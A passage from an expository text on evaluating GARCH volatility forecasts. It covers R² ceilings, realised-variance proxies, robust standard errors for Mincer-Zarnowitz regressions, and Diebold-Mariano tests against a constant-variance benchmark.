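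Andersen and Bollerslev answered the complaint about R² in 1998 by calculating the R² of a forecast with no faults at all. Suppose that the forecaster knows the conditional variance, so that h_t = σ²_t. The regression line then has a = 0 and b = 1, and R² is the share of the variance of squared returns that comes from changes in σ²_t:

R² = Var(σ²_t)/Var(r²_t).

Write the return as r_t = σ_t·z_t, as before, and let κ be the kurtosis of the standardised return z_t, which is the average of z⁴_t. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and it is 3 for the normal distribution. Choose units in which σ²_t averages 1, and call the average of σ⁴_t m. Then Var(σ²_t) = m − 1. Since r⁴_t = σ⁴_t·z⁴_t and the two factors are independent, Var(r²_t) = κm − 1. This gives

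R² = (m − 1)/(κm − 1).

The kurtosis sets a ceiling. Because κ is greater than 1, κ(m − 1) = κm − κ is smaller than κm − 1, and dividing both by κ(κm − 1) shows that

R² < 1/κ.

With normal shocks, even the true conditional variance explains less than a third of the variation in squared returns. With a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common choice for heavy-tailed returns, κ is 9 and the upper limit on R² is 11%. Conrad and Kleen, in *Two are better than one*, show that the limit holds for any process with a changing conditional variance, not only GARCH.

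For GARCH(1,1) it remains to find m. The model can be written as

σ²_t = ω + σ²_(t−1)·(α·z²_(t−1) + β),

where ω = 1 − α − β because the average variance is 1. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

m = 1 − (α + β)² + m·(κα² + 2αβ + β²),

and therefore

m = [1 − (α + β)²]/(1 − κα² − 2αβ − β²).

Putting this into the formula for R² leaves a factor of κ − 1 in both the numerator and the denominator. It cancels, and the result is

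R² = α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ).

For α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the R² is 0.01/0.1075, or 0.093. An exact forecast of tomorrow's variance would explain only 9.3% of the variation in squared returns, and its MSE would be 9.3% below that of the constant-variance forecast. Yesterday's squared return alone would explain 3.2%, because squared returns one day apart have a correlation of 0.179 in this model.

The kurtosis κ drops out because heavier tails have two offsetting effects. They make the squared return a noisier proxy, but they also make the conditional variance move more, since it depends on past squared returns. The formula holds only if κα² + 2αβ + β² is below 1, which for these values means a κ below 10.75. At or above that value, squared returns have infinite variance and the population R² is undefined. The reciprocal of 10.75 is 0.093, so the R² of a perfect forecast reaches its upper limit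 of 1/κ just as the formula stops applying.

Given the estimates for the mark and the yen, a perfect forecast would have an R² of 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. The mark's R² of 0.047 looks respectable by comparison, but the yen's 0.025 is only about a quarter of what a perfect forecast would achieve.

But R² is unstable over 260 days of squared returns. Andersen and Bollerslev measured each day's return from noon to noon, Greenwich time. When they ended the day at midnight instead, R² fell to 0.021 for the mark and 0.012 for the yen. With a year of daily data, the zero-slope test rejects only if R² is above about 0.015, so whether the yen forecast appeared to explain anything depended on the hour at which the day ended.

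Conrad and Kleen give another reason not to judge forecasts by R² alone, which is that the same model can have a higher R² in a period when its forecasts are further from the outcomes. They consider a model in which a slow-moving component shifts the level of variance up and down, with α = 0.05, β = 0.92 and normal shocks. Suppose that this component always averages 1, but the average of its square rises from 2 to 5, so that the market has more extreme spells. By the formulas above, the expected squared error of a perfect forecast then increases from about 4.4 to 10.9, while R² rises from 0.21 to 0.29. R² rises because it measures accuracy relative to the constant forecast, whose error grows even faster.

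### Measuring the outcome better

The ceiling on R² explains why it was low, but does not show that the forecasts were good. To test the forecasts, Andersen and Bollerslev used realised variance as a more accurate measure of the outcome. To see what to expect from it in theory, they first simulated a million days of exchange rates with continuously changing volatility, using parameters chosen to match their daily GARCH estimates, and compared the daily forecasts with the actual variation in the simulated rates.

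In the simulation for the mark, the actual daily variation had a variance of 0.166. The squared return, used as a measure of that variation, had a mean squared error of 1.138, about seven times that variance. The GARCH forecast had a mean squared error of 0.084. An analyst who compared the forecast with squared returns would have measured its error as 1.221, about 93% of which came from noise in the squared returns. Measured against the actual variation, the forecast explained about half of the variance (1 − 0.084/0.166).

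It could not explain much more than that, because volatility also changes during the day in ways that nobody can foresee the evening before. A forecaster could do somewhat better by using the path of prices within each day, which a daily GARCH model ignores.

Intraday returns removed most of the noise. The average squared error of the proxy fell from 1.138 with one return a day to 0.048 with hourly returns and 0.004 with five-minute returns. The table compares the R² values in the simulations with those for the actual exchange rates from October 1992 to September 1993. Every row uses the same forecasts with a different outcome.

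| Returns behind the proxy | Mark, simulated | Mark, actual | Yen, simulated | Yen, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.089 | 0.025 |
| Eight-hour | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.198 | 0.095 |
| Hourly | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.419 | 0.237 |
| Five-minute | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.488 | 0.392 |

The R² for the actual mark data rose tenfold, almost to the simulated value. With 260 days, the F statistic for testing a zero slope rises from about 13 to 237. The yen's R² stayed further below its simulated value, partly because of a few sharp movements during the year. Without the two days of highest realised variance, the yen's R² would have been 0.456.

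This settled the complaint that GARCH forecasts explain almost nothing, but R² cannot show whether the forecasts are usable without correction. Andersen and Bollerslev note that their models overestimated volatility on ordinary trading days because the models ignored the higher volatility that follows market closures. An R² of 0.479 does not reveal such a bias, and they did not report a, b or the MSE of a constant forecast for the actual exchange rates. Their evidence also comes from two currencies over a single year.

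Many older data sets have no intraday returns, but they often contain each day's high and low prices. Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a volatility proxy based on the gap between these prices, scaled to be unbiased. It was about as accurate as a realised variance built from two- or three-hour returns, and far more accurate than the squared daily return.

### Noise in the outcome and noise in the forecast

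Noise in the proxy lowers R² without moving the slope. Write the proxy as v_t = σ²_t + u_t, where the noise u_t averages zero given what people knew beforehand. The forecast h_t is part of what they knew, so u_t is uncorrelated with it, and

b = Cov(v, h)/Var(h) = Cov(σ², h)/Var(h).

The slope is the one that a regression on the true conditional variance would give, and the same argument applies to the intercept. The noise enters only through the variance of the outcome, which grows from Var(σ²) to Var(σ²) + Var(u). R² shrinks by the factor

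Var(σ²)/[Var(σ²) + Var(u)].

In the GARCH(1,1) example, Var(σ²) is 0.26 and Var(u) for the squared return is 2.52, which reduces R² from 1 to 0.093. A noisier outcome also makes the estimate of b less precise. The estimate is still right on average but may be far off in any one sample, and the zero-slope test will more often fail to detect real information in the forecast.

Noise in the forecast has a different effect. A model with estimated parameters gives h_t = σ²_t + w_t, where w_t is the forecaster's own error. If w_t is unrelated to σ²_t, the slope becomes

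b = Var(σ²)/[Var(σ²) + Var(w)],

which is below one. Andersen and Bollerslev warn of this downward bias, and collecting more intraday data for the outcome does not remove it. When the forecaster's errors vary as much as the conditional variance itself, b is one half, which is the point at which an unbiased forecast ties with the mean. With Var(σ²) = 0.26, this happens when the typical error reaches about 0.5, half the average variance.

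The early literature criticized GARCH forecasts for a low R² and for an intercept above zero or a slope below one. A noisy proxy for volatility can explain the low R², but it can explain the intercept and slope results only through sampling error in a short sample and the calibration test's tendency to reject too often when the outcome is a squared return. The rest has to come from the forecasts, as Klaassen's results suggest.

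Conrad and Kleen, citing work by Peter Hansen and Asger Lunde, note that with enough data, ranking one-day-ahead forecasts by their R² gives the same order whether the proxy is squared returns or the true variance itself is used. In a limited sample, though, the noise in squared returns may easily put the worse forecast first.

### How many days the zero-slope test needs

The cost of noise can be expressed in days of data. In a regression with well-behaved errors, the t-statistic for the slope is centred on

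√[n·R²/(1 − R²)],

with a standard deviation of about one. The 5% test rejects when it is beyond 1.96 in either direction. To reject nine times in ten, the centre has to be 1.28 higher than that, at 3.24. Squaring gives

n ≈ 10.5 × (1 − R²)/R²,

plus a few extra days to allow for estimating the error variance. The table shows the requirement for three values of R².

| R² | Typical case | Days for 90% power |
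|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | A GARCH forecast against actual squared returns | about 515 |
| 0.09 | A perfect GARCH(1,1) forecast against squared returns | about 110 |
| 0.50 | A GARCH forecast against five-minute realised variance | about 13 |

When squared returns measure volatility and the R² is 0.02, an analyst needs two years of trading days to detect the relationship between forecasts and volatility reliably. One year gives a power of only about 63%. Sceptics who found no significant relationship in a short sample were quite likely to have missed one that existed.

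These figures are lower limits. The last, 13 days, is too low, because with α + β = 0.95 half the effect of a shock on the forecast remains after 13 or 14 days. A sample that short would often fall within a single calm or turbulent spell, when the forecast hardly varies and a regression can't be estimated precisely. An R² of 0.5 describes the variation across many such spells.

The calculation also assumes that the regression errors have the same variance every day and no heavy tails. With a perfect forecast and squared returns as the outcome, the error is σ²_t(z²_t − 1), so its variance is highest on the volatile days that most influence the slope. In the GARCH(1,1) example with normal shocks, the fourth moment of σ²_t is about 11, so the large-sample variance of the estimated slope is 23 times what the ordinary formula gives. A test that allowed for this would need about 2,400 days instead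 of 110 for 90% power.

The larger figure should not be taken literally either, because it depends on rare and extreme spells that most samples of a few years do not contain. But it shows that the standard calculation can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even with normal shocks. Heavier tails make the problem worse. Luger calls the assumption of a finite fourth moment questionable for the shocks behind financial returns, and without it neither R² nor the F-statistic has its usual meaning when the outcome is a squared return. Realised variance reduces the problem because it averages many squared returns and depends less on any one of them.

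### Correcting R² for measurement error

A realised variance computed from five-minute returns still contains some noise, and one computed from hourly returns contains much more. The noise lowers R² by a known factor, so a researcher who can estimate the variance of the noise can correct for it. In 2005, Torben Andersen, Tim Bollerslev and Nour Meddahi published a correction of this kind that does not depend on a particular volatility model.

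Let u_t now be the difference between realised variance and the variation that took place during the day. The corrected value is

R²(corrected) = R² × Var(v)/[Var(v) − Var(u)].

The analyst can calculate Var(v) directly from the realised variances and estimate Var(u) from the intraday returns. If a return over a short interval is normal with mean zero and variance s², its square has a variance of 2s⁴ and its fourth power averages 3s⁴. Two thirds of the fourth power is therefore an unbiased estimate of the noise variance from that interval. Adding up these estimates over each day and averaging across days gives an estimate of Var(u).

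Andersen and Bollerslev's simulation for the Deutsche mark provides a check, because the variance of the noise and the right answer are both known. The actual variation in the simulation has a variance of 0.166, and a forecast compared directly with it has an R² of 0.495.

| Returns behind the proxy | Variance of the noise | R² before correction | R² after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1.138 | 0.063 | 0.495 |
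| Eight-hour | 0.381 | 0.151 | 0.498 |
| Hourly | 0.048 | 0.383 | 0.494 |
| Five-minute | 0.004 | 0.483 | 0.495 |

For hourly returns, for example, the factor is (0.166 + 0.048)/0.166, or 1.29, which raises R² from 0.383 to 0.494. The corrected R² is nearly the same in all four rows because the forecasts are identical.

The correction is much less reliable with actual daily data, where the researcher has to estimate the noise. With one return a day, the denominator is the small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, here 1.304 and 1.138. Price jumps are a problem at any frequency, because returns that contain them are not normal over a short interval. If the exchange rate jumps 2% within five minutes, two thirds of the fourth power of that return is 10.7, so one such jump in 250 days adds 0.043 to the estimate of Var(u). That is ten times the five-minute noise in the simulation,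 and it makes the corrected R² too high.

The correction also does not change the significance test. The extra noise makes the slope estimate less precise, and multiplying R² by 1.29 or by 8 does not restore that precision. Using the corrected R² in the formula for the zero-slope F would therefore overstate how precisely the data estimate the slope.

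## To 2009: The assumptions behind the F-test and the corrected regressions

The usual critical values for an F-statistic require regression errors e_t that average zero whatever the forecast was, have the same variance every day, and are unrelated from one day to the next. The coefficients a and b must stay the same throughout the sample. The forecasts must be fixed numbers, although in practice they come from models with estimated parameters. If the errors are not normal, the test also needs a large sample and variables whose higher moments are finite. Volatility data violate nearly all of these assumptions, but the zero-slope test remains valid under several violations that invalidate the calibration test.

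The calibration test assumes that the volatility proxy is unbiased. American stock exchanges are open for six and a half hours a day, so a realised variance built from 78 five-minute returns leaves out the overnight price change. If a fifth of the daily variance arises overnight, this proxy averages 0.8σ²_t, and a perfect forecast of the full day's variance gets a slope of 0.8. With enough data, the calibration test will reject that forecast. The zero-slope test is unaffected, because multiplying every outcome by 0.8 changes the slope and its standard error in the same proportion. Realised variance also has smaller errors from using a finite number of intervals. Li and Patton (2017) set out conditions under which these errors are negligible in large samples, so that standard tests of predictive accuracy keep their size.

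### Errors that grow with the variance

Write the proxy as v_t = σ²_t·η_t, where the multiplicative noise η_t averages one. For a squared return, η_t is the squared shock z²_t. If the forecast is perfect, the regression error is

e_t = v_t − h_t = σ²_t(η_t − 1).

The error averages zero, as it should, but its standard deviation is proportional to σ²_t. If shocks are normal and the proxy is the squared return, the standard deviation is 1.41 on a day when the variance is 1 and 5.66 on a day when the variance is 4. Using five-minute returns reduces these figures to 0.16 and 0.64, but the second is still four times the first, so a better proxy shrinks the errors without making their variance constant.

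The textbook formula for the variance of the estimated slope is

s²/Σ(h_t − h̄)²,

where s² is the average squared residual. It is correct if the size of the errors has nothing to do with how far the forecast is from its mean. In volatility data, the days with the highest forecasts have the most influence on the slope and also the largest errors. The econometrician Halbert White proposed in 1980 an estimate that allows for this:

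Σ(h_t − h̄)²ê²_t / [Σ(h_t − h̄)²]²,

where ê_t is the residual. Each day's squared residual now counts in proportion to that day's influence on the slope.

In the GARCH(1,1) example, the true variance of the slope estimate is 23 times the textbook figure, so in a very large sample a nominal 5% test of b = 1 would reject a perfect forecast about two times in three. The distortion is usually smaller with a few years of data.

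White's formula corrects the standard error but does not change the slope estimate, so a single crisis can still move the slope a long way. The formula also tends to understate the standard error in small samples, because a day with an extreme forecast pulls the fitted line towards its own outcome, which makes its residual smaller than the true error.

### If variance really is constant

If the benchmark is right, σ²_t equals σ² every day and the errors are σ²(η_t − 1). If the shocks are also independent and identically distributed, so are the errors. A GARCH forecast still moves, because the model reacts to noise, but its movements are unrelated to the errors that follow. The ordinary zero-slope F-test is therefore valid in large samples, provided η_t has a finite variance. For squared returns, this requires the shocks to have a finite fourth moment. White's correction is harmless but unnecessary.

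Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, also found that the standard test works if the expected return never changes, even when the predictor is highly autocorrelated. They studied regressions that predict monthly share returns from variables such as interest rates and dividend yields.

In small samples there is a minor bias, because the forecaster builds the forecast from past outcomes. An unusually high squared return today is an error in today's regression and also raises tomorrow's forecast. Robert Stambaugh derived the resulting bias for regressions of this type in 1999. For a GARCH forecast with fixed α and β and a truly constant variance, his formula gives a bias in the slope of about

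−(1 + 3β)/(nα).

With α = 0.10, β = 0.85 and 250 days, the slope averages −0.14 instead of zero, and its standard error is 0.33. A nominal 5% test rejects about 7% of the time. Nearly all of the false rejections have a negative slope, so a one-sided test for a positive slope avoids them and, if anything, rejects too rarely.

### If variance moves and the forecast misses it

The slope is also zero if variance changes but the forecast is unrelated to the changes, as it might be if someone predicted volatility from an irrelevant economic series. The regression errors then contain σ²_t minus its average, which stays high or low for weeks at a time. If the forecast also drifts slowly, the two can move together for a long stretch by coincidence, and the F-test counts each day of that stretch as independent evidence.

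For a forecast that is independent of volatility, the true variance of the slope is larger than the textbook figure by a factor of

1 + 2·Σ ρ_h(j)·ρ_v(j),

where ρ_h(j) and ρ_v(j) are the autocorrelations of the forecast and the proxy at a distance of j days, and the sum runs over all j from 1 upwards. In the GARCH(1,1) example, squared returns one day apart have a correlation of 0.179, which falls by 5% with each further day. The conditional variance itself has a correlation of 0.95 from one day to the next. The table shows how often an ordinary 5% zero-slope test would then find a worthless forecast significant in a large sample.

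| Correlation of the forecast with the previous day's | Squared return as proxy | Conditional variance measured exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 66% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 73% |

A more accurate proxy makes false positives more common, because the noise in squared returns masks much of the persistence in the variance, while a precise realised variance shows it. The textbook F-test is sound if the slope is zero because variance is constant. If the slope is zero but variance changes over time, a significant F-statistic for a persistent forecast may be a coincidence, even though it is correct to reject constant variance.

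Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the standard remedy in 1987. Let x_t = (h_t − h̄)ê_t. White's numerator is the sum of x²_t, and Newey and West add the products of values on nearby days:

Σx²_t + 2·Σ_j [1 − j/(L + 1)]·Σ_t x_t·x_(t−j), with j running from 1 to L.

The analyst chooses the number of lags L, and L = 0 gives White's formula. The weights decline with distance, which ensures that the estimated variance is never negative.

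Ferson and colleagues tested how well this works by simulating 824 months of returns, with a slowly moving expected return that accounted for 10% of the variance. In the GARCH example, the conditional variance accounts for a similar share (9.3%) of the variation in squared returns. The predictor was independent of the expected return, and both had an autocorrelation of 0.98. The simulated analyst used Newey-West standard errors and chose L by checking which of the first twelve residual autocorrelations were significant. A t-statistic had to reach 3.6, instead of the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level.

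The procedure failed because the noise in returns hid the persistence in the residuals, so the analyst chose too few lags. Adding lags helped only in very large samples. With 5,000 months and up to 240 lags, the required t-statistic fell to 2.23. With 66 months, letting the analyst look at 36 autocorrelations instead of 12 raised the required value from 2.9 to 4.8, because the estimated standard errors became erratic.

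Paye (2008), in *Do Macroeconomic Variables Predict Aggregate Stock Market Volatility?*, showed that the problem also occurs when the outcome is a realised variance. In simulations with 100 to 500 observations, tests of whether an irrelevant variable predicts variance rejected the null far too often, even with Newey-West-type standard errors, unless the regression also included enough lags of the variance. Paye recommended including these lags, but the regression then tests whether the forecast adds anything to recent volatility instead of whether it beats a constant.

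The problem affects published findings. Andersen and Varneskov (2021), in *Consistent Inference for Predictive Regressions in Persistent Economic Systems*, found that popular financial and macroeconomic variables significantly predict the realised variance of returns in standard least-squares tests, but not in a test designed for persistent variables. GARCH forecasts are less exposed to this risk because they come from the same returns whose variance they predict, so they will usually pick up some of any movement in that variance.

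### Overlapping horizons

Errors can be dependent even when variance is constant. Suppose that each day an analyst forecasts the variance of the next ten days. Today's outcome and tomorrow's share nine of their ten days, so one large return appears in ten successive outcomes. With constant variance, the correlation between outcomes j days apart is 1 − j/10.

Suppose variance is constant and the forecast is unrelated to returns but has an autocorrelation of 0.95. By the formula above, the true variance of the slope is then 8.5 times the textbook figure, and a textbook 5% test of a zero slope rejects about half the time. The textbook test is therefore reliable against a constant-variance benchmark only if the forecast periods do not overlap.

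Many analysts use Newey-West standard errors and set L to the number of overlapping days, here nine. Because the weights decline with the lag, the estimate captures only about 70% of the true variance of the slope, and the test still rejects about 10% of the time in a large sample. A larger L reduces the shortfall. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, mention an estimator that gives every overlapping lag its full weight. It is correct in large samples when the dependence stops after a known number of periods, but in a short sample it can produce a negative variance. The safest method is to keep only every tenth forecast, but this reduces 1,000 days to 100 observations.

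Economists use the same correction for other forecasts. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) contains a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of year-on-year inflation on monthly expectations, using Newey-West standard errors with twelve lags. Consecutive monthly observations of year-on-year inflation overlap by eleven months.

### Dividing through by the forecast

White's formula accepts that errors are unequal and adjusts the standard error. Patton and Sheppard proposed to make the errors equal instead. If the forecast is perfect, the error is h_t(η_t − 1), so dividing the whole regression by h_t gives

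v_t/h_t = a·(1/h_t) + b + ẽ_t,

where the new error ẽ_t = η_t − 1 has the same variance every day, provided that the variance of η_t does not change. Least squares then applies in its textbook form, and the test is still a = 0 and b = 1. Statisticians call this generalised least squares. In effect, it is a weighted regression in which a day with a forecast of 4 counts one sixteenth as much as a day with a forecast of 1.

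The weights are exact for squared returns if the shocks have constant kurtosis. They are only approximate for realised variance, because the precision of that proxy also depends on how volatility moves within the day. An analyst could estimate the precision separately, but Patton and Sheppard warn that the estimates are often so poor that dividing by the forecast may work better.

Dividing by the forecast also greatly weakens the moment conditions. With squared returns from a GARCH(1,1) model, the ordinary regression needs κα² + 2αβ + β² to be below 1, where κ is the kurtosis of the shocks. Lazar and Zhang (2022), in *Model Risk of Volatility Models*, fitted the model to daily S&P 500 returns from 2000 to 2010 and estimated α at 0.0770, β at 0.9205 and the degrees of freedom of a slightly skewed t distribution at about 7.2. Ignoring the skewness, κ is about 4.9 and the sum is 1.018, so the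 condition fails. It would fail even with normal shocks, for which κ is 3 and the sum is 1.007.

These sums are close enough to 1 that sampling error could account for the excess. Taken at face value, they mean that the share index's squared returns have infinite variance. The usual large-sample theory then fails for the ordinary calibration regression, even with White's formula. In the weighted regression, 1/h_t is at most 1/ω and the error is η_t − 1, so only the shocks need a finite fourth moment. With 7.2 degrees of freedom, they have one.

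In practice, this problem lets a few days decide the result. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) notes that many researchers share this concern, and that ranking forecasts by the R² of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression may be robust to noise in the proxy but still depend heavily on a few extreme observations.

Using the weighted regression to test for a zero slope causes two problems. First, dividing by h_t makes b the constant term and a the coefficient on 1/h_t. The F-statistic that software reports by default tests whether all coefficients except the constant are zero, so here it tests a = 0 instead of b = 0. Second, the weights are designed for a correct forecast. If variance is constant, the original errors already have equal variance, and dividing them by a changing forecast makes their variances unequal. The unweighted regression is therefore the better choice for testing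 against the constant-variance benchmark.

### What the simulations found

Patton and Sheppard measured how often these tests reject a perfect forecast. They simulated returns from the GARCH(1,1) model of the worked examples and built each day's normal shock from 78 smaller ones, so that they could compute realised variances from 78 five-minute or 13 half-hourly returns. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of four sample lengths. The table gives rejection rates at a nominal 5% level for the calibration test of a = 0 and b = 1. These rates do not show how often the zero-slope test gives the wrong result.

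| Proxy | Version of the test | 100 days | 250 days | 500 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared return | White | 23% | 16% | 12% | 10% |
| Squared return | Weighted | 11% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Squared return | Weighted, with White errors | 15% | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 13 intraday returns | White | 9% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 13 intraday returns | Weighted | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 78 intraday returns | White | 7% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
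| 78 intraday returns | Weighted | 6% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With squared returns and a year of data, the White version rejects a perfect forecast about one time in six, and even with four years of data it rejects twice as often as it should. Some of the early rejections of GARCH forecasts may well have been false for this reason. Weighting removes most of the excess rejections. Using White's formula on top of the weights makes the test worse in short samples, because the weights have already removed the unequal error variances it corrects for, and the formula adds noise.

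To measure power, Patton and Sheppard gave the forecaster the right long-run variance but the wrong persistence. The true α + β was 0.95, and the forecaster's ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. They adjusted the power comparison for differences in size. With squared returns, weighting raised power about as much as doubling the number of days. Intraday data raised it more. A sample of 100 days with 13 intraday returns each gave about the same power as 1,000 days of squared returns.

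They also regressed v_t/h_t on its own previous value and tested for an intercept of one and a slope of zero. If the forecast is perfect, the ratio should average one and be unpredictable. Even with 100 squared returns, the test had nearly the right size (7%), but it had less power than the others, particularly in the longer samples.

The simulations favour all the tests, because the shocks were normal and the forecaster knew the parameters exactly. Real returns have heavier tails, which would probably raise the rejection rates for squared returns.

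Information available beforehand should also not predict the errors of a perfect forecast. Patton and Sheppard describe an extended regression that adds variables known beforehand, such as the previous day's proxy or an indicator for a fall in the market, and also tests whether their coefficients are zero. This can detect faults that a and b do not show, such as a model's equal reaction to rises and falls when volatility increases more after falls.

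### Why logs and absolute values reject a perfect forecast

Because squared returns give so much influence to a few large moves, some researchers have replaced them with absolute returns or logarithms. The two regressions are

|r_t| = a + b·√h_t + e_t and log r²_t = a + b·log h_t + e_t.

Both reject a perfect forecast if the sample is long enough. In the regression with absolute returns, |r_t| = σ_t·|z_t|, so with a perfect forecast the intercept is zero and the slope is the average of |z_t|. That average is 0.80 for normal shocks and 0.74 for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

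In the log regression, log r²_t = log σ²_t + log z²_t. The slope is 1, as it should be, but the intercept is the average of log z²_t. This is −log 2 − 0.58, or about −1.27, for normal shocks and −1.57 for Student-t shocks with five degrees of freedom. The average is so low because log z²_t is a large negative number on days when the price hardly moves.

With normal shocks, log z²_t has a standard deviation of 2.22, so a simple test of whether the average log error is zero would reject a perfect forecast nine times in ten with only about 32 trading days of data. The same forecast passes when the test uses squared returns without the log transformation.

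Dividing absolute returns by 0.80 or adding 1.27 to the logs corrects for this, but only if the shocks are normal. If they have a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, dividing by 0.80 still leaves a slope of 0.92 for a perfect forecast. Using realised variance makes the problem much smaller. With normal shocks and constant volatility within the day, the intercept in the log regression is about −0.08 for 13 intraday returns and −0.01 for 78.

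These transformations do not cause this problem for the zero-slope test. If variance is constant and the shocks have the same distribution every day, log r²_t is a constant plus independent noise, and the true slope is zero. The logarithm also reduces the influence of extreme returns, so the test does not need a finite fourth moment. But the analyst has to decide how to handle days with a return of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A significant slope shows only that the forecast moves with the typical size of returns, not that it is accurate in units of variance.

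### Coefficients that change

The regression assumes one intercept a and one slope b for the whole sample. Suppose the conditional variance is 1 during the first 500 days and 2 during the next 500, and the forecasts average 1 and 2 in the two halves. Within each half, the forecasts have a variance of 0.05 and are unrelated to the outcomes. With squared returns and normal shocks, the slope for the whole sample is 0.83 and the F-statistic for a zero slope is 41.

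This F-statistic reflects a single event, the change in level, which the forecaster got right and the constant benchmark did not. The forecast's daily movements were worthless, yet the test makes the sample look like 1,000 days of evidence in its favor. Newey-West errors help little, because the forecast and the outcome share only one swing. Running the regression separately on each half would show a slope of zero in both. *New Robust Inference for Predictive Regressions* lists structural breaks and regime switching in volatility, along with jumps and heavy-tailed predictors, among the features that can distort the standard tests.

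### Forecasts from estimated models

A forecaster has to estimate ω, α and β, and errors in the estimates affect every forecast. West and McCracken worked out when these errors matter for regression tests. They distinguished three ways of estimating a model. A fixed scheme estimates the parameters once, from the first R observations, and uses them for all P forecasts. A recursive scheme re-estimates them each period from all the data so far, and a rolling scheme does so from the latest R observations.

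For tests of a zero average error and of a slope of one, in linear models estimated by least squares, they found that estimation error multiplies the variance of the test's coefficient by a simple factor:

| Scheme | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 + P/R |
| Recursive | 1 |
| Rolling, P no larger than R | 1 − (P/R)²/3 |
| Rolling, P larger than R | 2R/(3P) |

Dividing the t-statistic by the square root of the factor corrects the test. In the recursive scheme, two effects of estimation error cancel exactly, so the usual test needs no change. If these results held for GARCH, the factor would be 1.5 for a model estimated on 1,000 days and used unchanged for the next 500, and an unadjusted 5% test would reject a correct model about 11% of the time.

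In their simulations, the unadjusted test that the average error is zero rejected as much as 52% of the time under the fixed scheme, with 25 observations for estimation and 175 forecasts. The adjustment worked well for the fixed scheme but badly for the rolling one when forecasts greatly outnumbered the observations in each window. With a window of 100 and 400 forecasts, the adjusted test of the slope rejected 41% of the time. This is probably because a short window keeps producing noisy parameter estimates however long the evaluation lasts, and noise in a forecast pushes its slope below one.

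Patton and Sheppard take the forecasts as given, so they do not need to correct for error in the estimated parameters. Their test evaluates the forecasts as issued, including any such error, whereas West and McCracken's evaluates the model at its true parameter values. A bank that will use the forecasts needs Patton and Sheppard's test, because estimation error affects the forecasts it will use, while an economist who wants to know whether GARCH describes the market correctly needs West and McCracken's.

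The zero-slope test against a constant variance needs no adjustment, as long as the forecaster estimated the parameters from earlier data. The outcome v_t does not depend on any estimated parameter, and if variance is constant, the next error is unrelated to the forecast whatever values of α and β the forecast uses. However, when variance is constant, the estimate of α tends to be close to zero, so the forecast hardly varies and the data can barely determine the slope.

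## 1995 to 2011: Comparing average losses instead

A forecast with a significant slope contains information, but someone who has to use it as issued needs to know whether its average loss is lower than the constant's. A direct test computes the average loss of each forecast and checks whether the difference is statistically significant.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed such a test. According to Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, the journal *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a quarter-page report that expressed bewilderment at why anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995, and it became one of the standard tools of forecasting. To compare a volatility forecast h_t with a constant c, an analyst takes four steps:

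1. Choose a loss function L and score both forecasts in every period.
2. Calculate the loss difference d_t = L(v_t, c) − L(v_t, h_t), which is positive in periods when the forecast did better than the constant.
3. Average the differences over all n periods to get d̄, and estimate the standard error of d̄, allowing for correlation between the differences on nearby days.
4. Divide d̄ by its standard error. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, this statistic follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond 1.96 in either direction rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

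Regressing d_t on a constant alone, with Newey-West standard errors, gives the same result. The forecast errors can be biased, skewed or correlated with each other. The test requires only that the loss differences have a constant mean, constant autocovariances and a finite, positive variance. Diebold recommends checking this by plotting the differences and looking for trends and breaks.

*ForeComp* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, explains that Diebold and Mariano originally calculated the standard error using only autocorrelations at lags shorter than the forecast horizon. For one-day forecasts, this leaves just the ordinary sample variance. The shortcut assumes that the forecasts are optimal, and a constant forecast is not optimal if variance changes over time, so an analyst who uses a constant as the benchmark should include some lags anyway.

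### A forecast against a constant

With squared error as the loss, the difference simplifies to

d_t = (v_t − c)² − (v_t − h_t)² = (h_t − c)(2v_t − h_t − c).

The term v²_t cancels, so a huge return adds nothing to d_t if the two forecasts agreed that day. In the invented five-day example at the start, the 3% fall on the first day accounted for about 85% of each forecast's MSE, but that day's loss difference is zero. The other four differences are 4.16, −2.90, 1.29 and −1.69. The five average 0.17 with a standard deviation of 2.45, so the standard error is 2.45/√5 = 1.10 and the statistic is 0.16. The small-sample correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold published in 1997 lowers the statistic to 0.14 and raises the critical value to 2.78. The statistic is far below the critical value, so the GARCH forecast's lower MSE is not evidence that it is better.

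In the example of 1,000 days, the forecast had a slope of 0.4, a zero-slope F of 16, and an MSE 0.05 higher than the constant's. If the forecasts and the regression errors are normal and independent, the standard error of that MSE difference is also about 0.05, which gives a Diebold-Mariano statistic of −1.0. The analyst can be sure that the forecast contains information, but not that using it as issued is worse than using the constant.

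If the same forecast were calibrated, with a slope of 1, the Diebold-Mariano statistic would be 5.1, about half the t-statistic of 10.5 for testing a zero slope. It would be smaller because, by the MSE decomposition, an unbiased forecast beats the constant only if b exceeds one half, and a slope of 1 is half as far from one half as it is from zero. The Diebold-Mariano test therefore needs about four times as many days as the zero-slope test to detect a calibrated forecast. With an R² of 0.02, it needs about 2,060 days, or eight years of trading, for 90% power, while the zero-slope test needs about 515.

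### Losses that rank forecasts correctly

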